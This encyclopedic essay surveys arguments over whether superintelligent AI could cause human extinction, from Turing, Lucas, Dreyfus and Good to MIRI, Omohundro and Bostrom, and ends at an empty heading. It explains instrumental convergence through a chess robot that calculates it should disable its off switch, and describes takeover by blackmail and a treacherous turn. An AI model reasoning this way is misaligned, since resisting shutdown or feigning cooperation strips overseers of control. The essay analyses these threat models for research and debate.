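# Doubting superintelligence and expecting it to be good: how AI researchers answer the argument for human extinction

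## Two reasons for not fearing superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that would far exceed the best humans, or large organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet. Several of the best-known scientists in the field think it could kill everyone. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

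Many other AI researchers reject the warning. Some doubt that anyone can build superintelligence, or can build it soon. Others expect it, perhaps within a few years, and think that people will keep control of it or that it will make the world rich. Researchers in either group may put the chance of AI ending humanity at about one per cent, but for very different reasons. A leap in AI capability would therefore give the doubters more cause for alarm than the optimists, who already expected it.

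### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but writers differ widely on how capable it must be. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and gives AI systems the cognitive tests that psychologists use on people. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place AGI at roughly the level of the median human and superintelligence at the point where a system outperforms large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and defined AGI for them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is already most of the way to superintelligence. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in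 *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer the term "transformative AI" for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and so could automate all human labour. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" could refer to any of these, so readers need the forecaster's definition to interpret it.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend, and those intentions can differ. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) define misalignment as a propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. Growiec and Prettner also distinguish two uses of the word. Engineers "align" today's chatbots by training them on human ratings to produce fewer unwanted outputs, whereas aligning a superintelligence would mean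 making the goals of a far more capable agent compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind. One of the main disputes between optimists and their critics is whether good behaviour in chatbots is evidence that a superintelligence would behave well.

### The argument for extinction

Some of the bluntest statements of the danger come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the technical side of the problem for two decades. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon and forcefully. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares, defend a chain of claims that comes down to five steps:

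1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. People will build it within a period that matters.
3. Its goals will not reliably be ours.
4. It could overcome human resistance.
5. Most or all people would die.

Step 1 depends on the idea that nothing special happens at the human level of intelligence. MIRI observes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that the birth canal limited the brain size of an animal that walks upright, a limit data centres don't have. A favourite precedent is the game of Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. This precedent is useful only to the extent that science, business and war resemble a board game with fixed rules and a clear winner, and a doubter will say that they don't.

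The phrase "a period that matters" in step 2 can cover very different lengths of time. MIRI wrote in 2025 that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), considers a few thousand years, and on that scale an objection about the limits of current technology is much weaker. People who expect superintelligence soon usually rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better. Capability could rise at an accelerating rate, known as an intelligence explosion, if each round of improvement makes the next one easier, but the process may peter out if each round makes the next one harder.

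The word "goals" in step 3 means less than it seems to. For MIRI, a system has a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome, whether or not it feels anything. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense because it plays to win and switches to another plan when an opponent blocks one.

Two claims support this step. The first is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, intelligence alone will not make a machine kind. The thesis shows only that bad goals are possible, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they are likely because of the way companies train AI. Engineers do not write goals into a modern model. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody knows in advance which internal drives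 will result. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar. Their descendants, with more power over their surroundings, invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste but contains no energy. A machine that learned to earn human approval in training might likewise discover, once it had the means, that drugging people produces more approval than helping them.

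MIRI splits the engineering problem into choosing the right goal (outer alignment) and getting any chosen goal into the system (inner alignment). It considers both unsolved and inner alignment the more basic problem.

The argument gets from wrong goals to open conflict through instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. A system cannot reach its goal if someone switches it off or retrains it to pursue something else, so almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to prevent both and to acquire computers, energy and money. For step 4, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a system would win because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster than people, work around the clock, and pay, blackmail or persuade humans to act for it. They decline to predict how it would win, but a spectator can likewise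 be sure that the chess program Stockfish will beat any human without being able to name its moves. Critics contest the analogy's assumption that thought is the decisive resource. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a web page that collects such objections, includes the remark that the most intelligent humans are not the most powerful ones.

Step 5 does not require malice. Most people would prefer orangutans to thrive, but people still destroy orangutan forests because they have other uses for the land. Growiec and Prettner make the same point about energy, which humans need and which is in finite supply. After a takeover, the machine would decide who gets it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicide" for events that kill all or almost all humans, the outcome in step 5. It also lists cases in which states, institutions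 or individuals use AI to kill on purpose, so the five-step argument covers only some of the ways AI could end humanity.

The last of the five steps has the least argument to support it. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a similar chain, in which people build capable agents and fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare. That chain ends with AI systems controlling the future and steering it against human interests, but not with everybody dying. Some readers accept all the earlier steps and see no reason to conclude that everybody dies.

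### Where doubters and optimists leave the chain

The conclusion depends on all five steps, so a person can reject it by denying any one of them. Doubters deny step 1 or step 2, while optimists accept both and deny step 3 or step 4. Optimists think either that the machine's goals will be acceptable or that people will be able to stop it if they are not.

Doubters fall into three groups. Some think superintelligence is impossible in principle, or even incoherent, because intelligence is a bundle of different capacities rather than a single quantity that a machine could have more of. (Cappelen and colleagues answer the charge of incoherence with Bostrom's example of a being that has exactly the thoughts of a human, a trillion times faster.) Others accept that superintelligence is possible but think present methods will not achieve it, for instance because larger language models will never learn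 to plan. Still others expect machines that surpass people in many respects but are less powerful than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sympathetic to this last view, on which progress will continue, but more slowly and unevenly than the believers expect.

The optimists are just as divided. Some think a superintelligence would be good by nature, because any sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise what is right and act on it. This view denies the orthogonality thesis. A second view, more common among engineers, is that superintelligence will be controllable by design, because developers will learn to choose its goals, watch its behaviour and switch it off when necessary. The third is that the outcome would be good even if machines replaced us. People who hold this view can accept all five steps of the argument,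 and that humanity ends, but reject the assumption that this would be a loss.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of public speakers on AI risk, records a gentler argument related to the idea of machines as heirs. Humanity already faces nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, the argument goes, and superintelligence is more likely to rescue people from self-destruction than to cause it. The paper also records the suggestion that future generations might be people, machines or hybrids of the two. Like the idea of machines as heirs, the rescue argument doesn't dispute the five steps. It weighs the risk from superintelligence against other dangers, so its strength depends on how large those dangers are without AI.

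Some people fit neither group well. Someone might expect superintelligence to arrive eventually and escape human control, and deny only step 5. Cappelen and colleagues describe futures of this sort, in which the machines lose interest in Earth and leave, or rule it and keep humans in a kind of wildlife refuge. "Optimist" is an odd label for someone who expects the refuge. Someone who thinks governments will ban the technology in time denies step 2, as a doubter does, but does so out of fear of steps 3 to 5. Gary Marcus is also a borderline case. Cappelen and colleagues cite him for the view that scaling up language models will not produce AGI, which leaves open whether other methods could.

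The hardest views to distinguish are that AI will be less powerful than people imagine and that it will be powerful but controllable, because people express both by saying "AI could never take over". One can tell which view a speaker holds by asking whether they think the machine would outperform the best human organisations at nearly everything. A speaker who says no doubts superintelligence, while one who says yes still has to explain how humans would stay in charge of a more powerful machine.

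### Two ways to reach one per cent

People who work on AI often express their fears as p(doom), their estimate of the overall probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The highest figure it lists is 99.99%, from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no percentage but calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, whose figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is guessing.

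Even as a guess, one number hides the difference between doubters and optimists, because it is a product of two. Leaving aside catastrophes that do not involve superintelligence,

p(doom) = probability of superintelligence × probability of catastrophe if superintelligence exists.

The second factor is the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives. Suppose a doubter puts the probability of superintelligence at 2% and the conditional risk at 50%, while an optimist puts them at 80% and 1.25%. Both have a p(doom) of 1%. The table shows their estimates after two changes of mind.

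| | Doubter | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 2% × 50% = 1% | 80% × 1.25% = 1% |
| Each comes to give superintelligence 80% | 80% × 50% = 40% | 80% × 1.25% = 1% |
| Each comes to put conditional risk at 50% | 2% × 50% = 1% | 80% × 50% = 40% |

The doubter's p(doom) is low almost entirely because the doubter doesn't expect superintelligence to arrive. From the starting estimates, a one-point increase in the probability of its arrival, in percentage points, adds 0.5 points to the doubter's p(doom) and about 0.0125 to the optimist's. A one-point increase in the probability of extinction if it does arrive adds 0.02 points to the doubter's p(doom) and 0.8 to the optimist's. The doubter should therefore worry when an AI does something previously out of reach, and the optimist should worry when a model deceives its developers.

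The example changes one factor and holds the other fixed, which real evidence rarely does. A sudden leap in capability, for instance, might change both. It would make superintelligence more likely, and it would raise the conditional risk by leaving less time to solve alignment. But researchers might also learn from it what kind of machine is coming, which would lower that risk by making the control problem easier to study. Someone who updates on the leap has to decide which of these effects is larger.

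Growiec and Prettner carry the decomposition further, with four probabilities. Write p₁ for the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ for the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ for the chance that its goals are misaligned when it does, and p₄ for the chance that an AI with good goals at the outset goes wrong later and cannot correct itself. Two branches of this tree end in disaster:

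p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If arrival, takeover, misalignment and late failure each have a probability of 50%, the total risk of extinction is about 19%. If arrival is certain, takeover and misalignment are each 30%, and late failure is 50%, the total is about 20%. The totals are nearly equal, but the risk given arrival is about 38% in the first case and 20% in the second. Growiec and Prettner offer such values as illustrations, and knew of nobody who had asked experts for the components. Most published figures are totals, so a reader cannot tell from the figure alone whether the person who gave it doubts that superintelligence will arrive or expects it to be good.

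People whose p(doom) is low because they doubt that superintelligence will arrive can still be pessimistic about AI. Some think a superintelligence would be very dangerous but do not expect to see one. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) report in *AI Risk Skepticism* that a frequent argument is that superintelligent machines are hundreds or thousands of years off, so work on their dangers is wasted now even if the dangers are real. Other doubters expect serious harm from weaker systems. Bengio and colleagues define "passive loss of control" as a scenario in which people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that human control erodes. This does not require a superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of human-level AIs in charge of much of the economy and the weapons, in strategic competition with people. If that could end in destruction, denying step 1 does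 not bring the risk to zero, and the simple product above understates it.

Others think AI will not kill humanity because something else will destroy civilisation first. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* cites a UK poll in which 61% of the respondents who put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% gave this reason.

People who expect superintelligence to be good can still think it carries risk. Even if a good outcome is 80% or 90% likely, the remaining 10–20% is a large risk when everyone's life is at stake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, according to Axios. That leaves at least a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and his company continues to build AI.

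Dividing researchers into doubters and optimists helps to analyze their arguments, but other writers divide the field differently. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy separate "denialists", who dismiss the danger, from "skeptics", who admit some danger but question its extent. They sort people by how much risk each concedes and ignore where each stops accepting the argument. Field found that experts cluster around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. A doubter who thinks AI will never be more than a tool could hold the first view, and so could an optimist who expects superintelligence to follow orders.

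Individuals also combine the positions. In the UK poll, about a third of those with very low estimates said that AI would not be able to defeat humanity, about a third said that it would not want to, and 61% expected an earlier collapse. These shares add up to well over 100%, so some respondents must have given more than one reason. Someone who is not nearly certain that AI will never become extremely powerful also needs some optimism about its safety to keep their risk estimate low. Cappelen and colleagues consider someone who is 80% sure that it never will, whether because the science stalls or because governments ban the research. To keep the total risk under 5%, that person must also be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if such AI did arrive.

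## 1950 to 2013: whether machines could surpass people, and whether they would be kind

Almost as soon as there were computers, philosophers doubted that a machine could equal the human mind. Arguments about how a superior machine would treat people came later, and several of the first writers to make them assumed that it would treat people well. By 2013 the main arguments of both doubters and optimists were in print, along with the replies that critics still use.

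### Turing and his objectors

The British mathematician Alan Turing helped found computer science. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he said he thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and he replaced it with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would do well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He then answered nine objections.

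Turing called one objection "heads in the sand": the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope they can't. He observed that people rarely say this openly, but that it affects most who think about the subject, especially intellectuals, because they base their belief in human superiority on the power of thought. He offered them consolation instead of refuting the objection. His remark explains why people doubt that machines can think, but it doesn't answer any good arguments they may have.

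In 1951, Turing warned that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He thought that even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

Another group of objections took the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing's examples of X included being kind, telling right from wrong, learning from experience and doing something really new. He suspected that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and useless outside one narrow purpose. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English. The comparison is a fair warning against arguing from the machines of the day to all possible machines, but it gives no reason to think that a machine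 could do anything on the list.

The mathematical objection was more serious because it started from a proof. In the 1930s Turing and others had shown that for any digital computer, even one with unlimited memory, there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer. Some people assumed that the human intellect has no such limit and concluded that it must be superior. Turing replied that nobody had proved this assumption. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that a person who finds a question one machine gets wrong has not beaten all machines at once, since another machine might be cleverer still.

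### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought that Turing had dismissed the objection too easily. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) rebuilt it on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which have fixed axioms and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system S that is strong enough for simple arithmetic, a formula G that amounts to "G cannot be proved in S". If S contained a proof of G, one could check that proof within S and so derive "G can be proved in S", which contradicts G. So if S is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, it contains no proof of G, and G is true because that is what it states.

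Lucas applied this to machines. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so someone could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules. Whatever the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of the resulting system. That system has its own formula G, which the machine can never produce as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can be a complete model of the mind.

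Adding G to the machine's axioms produces a new system with its own unprovable formula, and the same happens however often one repeats the step. A machine that adds such formulas automatically has the same limit, because it must follow some definite rule, and a system that includes this rule has an unprovable formula too. Turing had pointed out that nobody beats all machines at once. Lucas replied that he didn't need to, because anyone who believes that the mind is a machine must eventually name one particular machine, and he needed to find only one thing which that machine could not do.

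The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He held that mathematicians see the truth of such formulas by an insight that no algorithm captures, and guessed that the brain does this through physical processes that science does not yet understand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if the argument is sound, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human, even in principle.

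Most critics attack the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if S is consistent, and a machine can prove that as well as a mathematician can. To conclude that G is true, one must also know that S is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If S models Lucas's own mind, he has to know that his mind is consistent, and it is hard to see how he could. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply.

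Lucas answered that people do contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw one side when they notice, whereas in an inconsistent formal system everything is provable. He also thought it reasonable for people to assert their own consistency on informal grounds, since thought would be impossible if they could not assume it. But people who correct their contradictions are only trying to be consistent, and may not succeed. Lucas recalled that early set theory seemed like common sense until somebody found a contradiction in it. His argument also depends on letting a person assert things on informal grounds while counting everything a machine asserts as a theorem. A machine could also adopt its own consistency as a working assumption, with the same risk of being wrong.

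The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) that Lucas's argument looked like a "logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley's counter-example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, yet nobody concludes that his mind is inferior to theirs. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that the argument may show only that if we are machines, we cannot find out which machine we are.

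Even if Lucas's Gödelian argument were sound, it would give little comfort to someone worried about superintelligence. Lucas granted that machines might outdo human minds "in nearly all respects", and called the question on which they fail niggling, even trivial. A machine that couldn't prove its own Gödel formula could still design better weapons than people can. Lucas also allowed that a sufficiently complicated artefact might come to have a mind of its own and answer Gödel's question correctly. He would no longer have called it a machine "within the meaning of the act", but that definition wouldn't prevent anyone from building it.

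### Dreyfus and the skill that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, based his argument on existing AI programs. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had followed the same pattern of dramatic early success, bold predictions and then unexpected difficulty. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960, the chess program Simon had written with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

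Dreyfus thought the programs stalled because they did not work the way people think. A chess program of the time searched through moves and replies, while a strong player notices at once which part of the board matters without examining the rest. Dreyfus thought no one could program three human abilities into a digital computer: a marginal awareness of the whole situation that guides attention, the ability to tell what is essential from what is accidental, and tolerance of ambiguity. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that such know-how depends on the body, because people acquire it by moving about in the world, having needs and growing up among other people, and a computer does none of these things.

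Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later developed the point into an account of expertise. They argued that novices perform poorly because they follow explicit rules, whereas experts have stopped relying on rules, and their skill includes knowing when to break one. If they are right, programmers who ask experts for their rules will get only a novice's rules.

AI researchers reacted with hostility. Seymour Papert of MIT complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus had revived "the old game of generating curious arguments". A story also spread that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever play good chess. Martin and Williams (2025) found in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* that he had not said this. He accepted that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, as they are in chess, but claimed that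 chess was not computable in practice.

Martin and Williams explain the reasoning behind this claim as a process of elimination. A computer might trace every possible line of play in chess, but Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated that there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. It might use a mathematical shortcut, like the one that guarantees a win in the matchstick game nim, but nobody knew of one for chess. Or it might narrow the search with experts' rules of thumb, but Dreyfus thought these would never capture what experts know.

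Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched deeply and discarded weak lines, but it also used a method that Dreyfus had not considered. It stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position from one of them came up, the program gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often chosen and that had led to wins. This let it draw on the grandmasters' expertise without anyone having to explain why those moves were good.

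Machine learning turned this into a general method. Engineers train a neural network on many examples, and nobody has to state the rules. Dreyfus was therefore right about human skill, and his point is one reason engineers now train systems instead of trying to write down everything an expert knows. But that doesn't mean a computer can't have the skill. In 1950 Turing had considered a similar argument, that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He suspected that it confused "rules of conduct" with "laws of behaviour". A person may follow no rule they could state, while their brain still obeys laws that a computer could imitate.

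In 1965 Dreyfus had allowed for further progress, but only with "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the human brain was the only prototype. Later, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described two rival schools of AI, one using computers to manipulate symbols and the other using them to model the brain. The second school won, but on ordinary digital computers. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, judge that deep learning exceeded even optimistic forecasts and reached human level in some image and text tasks. These systems had no bodies, needs or childhood, which is strong evidence that competence with language does not require them, but weaker evidence about physical skills such as carpentry or nursing.

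### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Lucas and Dreyfus asked whether a machine could do what people do. I. J. Good, a statistician and former colleague of Turing's, asked what would follow if it could. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby could then be built at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below the level of gifted people, but he would have bet against it.

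Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument in the form that later writers repeat. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, quote the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

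Good's argument depends largely on his definition. If a machine is better than people at everything intellectual, it is also better at designing machines. The definition does not determine how fast the process would then run, which economists later studied with models of growth, but Good had no doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow.

In 1965 Good, the believer, and Dreyfus, the doubter, had similar views about method. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and Dreyfus thought progress would have to wait for a computer like the brain. They disagreed about how soon anyone could build one.

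Good opened his paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He also thought that people would never have to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. An article in Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage almost always leave out both the opening claim and this condition. The condition is odd because people could rely on the machine's explanation only if the machine were already docile.

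Good had already considered the machines' aims in a 1959 lecture, where he said that an explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1962 he wrote of machines "properly 'motivated'". He answered the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain cannot have motives by saying that a homing missile behaves as if it had them. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. To guard against conflict, he proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations.

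Others doubted that an ultraintelligent machine could be docile. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence of his idea, which was that the machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Good changed his mind too. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in 1998 Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be replaced by "extinction".

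### Expecting a good outcome

Several of the writers who took machine superiority most seriously looked forward to it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. He did not promise that people would stay in charge, and his optimism did not depend on it. He regarded the machines as humanity's offspring, who would carry its culture further than biology could. This was an early form of the idea that machines might be worthy successors.

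In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast machines at the human level by 2029 and, by 2045, a "singularity" in which machine intelligence vastly exceeds all human intelligence. He expected people to keep up by merging with the machines, partly through tiny devices in their brains. He accepted that no purely technical safeguard would hold against a greater intelligence, but he expected the machines to share our values because they would have grown out of human society and human bodies. That argument doesn't apply to a superintelligence that a company trains in a data centre before people have merged with machines.

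Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the strongest advocates of the extinction argument, began as an optimist. In the late 1990s, while still a teenager, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, to speed it up. In a series of blog posts in 2008, he reconstructed why he had thought it should be built whether or not some goals really are better than others. If some are, a mind much smarter than ours would discover which ones and pursue them. If none are, nothing is at stake, and building the machine can do no harm.

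He gave up this argument over the next few years, and both halves of it failed. If there are no objectively better goals, it still matters to people whether they and their children live, so there is something to lose. If there are such goals, a superintelligence still might not pursue them, for a reason that became central to his later work. Yudkowsky had pictured a superintelligence as an ideal thinker who sees what is right and is drawn to it. He came to think of it as a mechanism that steers the world towards certain outcomes, which depend on how people built it. Unless they built it to respond to goodness, it would treat a moral discovery like any other fact.

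In 2008 Yudkowsky used the covers of old science-fiction magazines to illustrate the mistake of expecting a machine to be drawn to kindness because people are. The covers often showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had assumed that any creature would find her attractive, but her attractiveness depends on how human brains respond to her. Yudkowsky's institute changed its purpose as his views changed. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

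### A chess robot with a reason to stay switched on

Two claims, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, replaced this early optimism. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that systems with harmless goals will behave harmfully unless people design them carefully. In a March 2008 talk in Memphis, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

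*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the orthogonality thesis its name and its standard defence. It defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If engineers keep making the chess robot better at these things, it will predict its opponents more accurately, then the chess federation, then the electricity market. None of these improvements changes its goal, which is still chess. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

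Now give the robot an off switch. Suppose that it values only the number of games it wins and expects to win ten a day for the next 1,000 days. Its owners will toss a coin tonight to decide whether to switch it off for good. If the robot does nothing, it can expect

½ × 10,000 + ½ × 0 = 5,000 wins.

If it can disable the switch by giving up two days of play, it can expect 9,980 wins. A planner that picks the action with the most expected wins will disable the switch, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. "Convergence" means that the calculation would be the same if the robot were counting paperclips or digits of pi. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic, while adults continued to dispute it loudly.

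Similar calculations produce the other tendencies on Omohundro's list. If the owners reprogram the robot to play draughts, it will win no more chess games, so it has a reason to protect its present goal. A better algorithm would improve its play in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself. It also has a reason to acquire computers and energy, because they would let it play more chess, and its goal includes no concern for harm to their previous owners.

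The result depends on how the engineers write the goal. Omohundro points out that if they tell the robot to maximise the number in an internal register that counts its wins, the best plan is to increase the number without playing. Bostrom lists cases in which an agent would have good reason to change its own goals, for instance to make a promise credible. He also notes that an agent with powerful competitors may lose more than it gains by gathering resources. The result also depends on the numbers in the example. If disabling the switch would mean 6,000 fewer wins, the robot does better to leave it alone.

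That last case is less reassuring than it seems. Bostrom describes an agent that cooperates with people while this serves its goal, and turns on them when it expects to do better without them. Until then, its behaviour would look like that of a machine that cared about people.

One objection to the convergence argument is that it does not apply to real programs. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches. The program cannot plan to protect its power supply because it cannot consider power supplies at all, and more computing power would not change that. This is correct about ordinary chess programs, but the convergence argument requires an agent with a goal that concerns the world beyond the board and a model of the world that includes itself and its off switch. A system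 that books travel, runs experiments or manages a company needs such a model to do its job, so the objection applies to narrow tools but not to the general agents that the extinction argument is about.

Another reply is to give the machine a modest goal. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still raise the probability that there are 32 by recounting them with better and better instruments. If nothing else in its goal competes for the resources, it has no reason to stop. The example shows that a goal that sounds modest to a person may not limit what a machine does. It doesn't rule out modest goals altogether, because a designer could penalize the use of resources or set a point at which the machine stops checking.

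### Would a superintelligence discover what is right?

Yudkowsky's early view still has defenders, and it is the main philosophical objection to orthogonality. They hold that a truly intelligent being would not spend its existence on chess or paperclips, because it would realize that other things matter more. This would protect humanity only if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them, and discovering them would move that mind to act on them.

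The last condition is the easiest to attack. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs motivate action only when combined with a desire. On that view, the chess robot could learn that cruelty is wrong and do nothing about it, just as a person can learn the rules of a religion without joining it. Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, the robot might have a stronger desire that overrides them. It might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truth. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

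The moral philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares in the ordinary way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom's point holds even so, because the man could still be very good at getting what he wants, and therefore dangerous to anyone in his way.

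Defenders of the objection can protest that Bostrom wins by defining "intelligence" as only skill in choosing means, which settles nothing about ends. They are right that people usually mean more by the word, including the ability to ask whether one's aims are worth having. But the danger comes from skill in planning, whether or not a machine that lacks wisdom deserves to be called intelligent. Its defenders would have to show that nobody can build a powerful planner without moral insight, and no one had shown this. Able people have served terrible causes, which is discouraging but not decisive, because no human has been far more intelligent than all the others.

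Even if a superintelligence discovered moral truth and followed it, that truth might not favour us, a difficulty the objection's defenders seldom mention. If the truth were that resources should go to whichever beings can enjoy them most, a perfectly moral machine might give the Earth to machines that could enjoy it more than we can.

The orthogonality thesis does not settle which minds engineers will build. Bostrom thought it possible to build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but probably easier to build one that values only calculating the digits of pi. That was a reasonable guess when programmers had to write a goal in code, because a program to calculate pi takes a few lines and "human welfare" has no agreed definition. It applies less clearly to systems that learn from human writing, which contains far more about human values than about the digits of pi.

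### What AI's leading researchers thought in 2009

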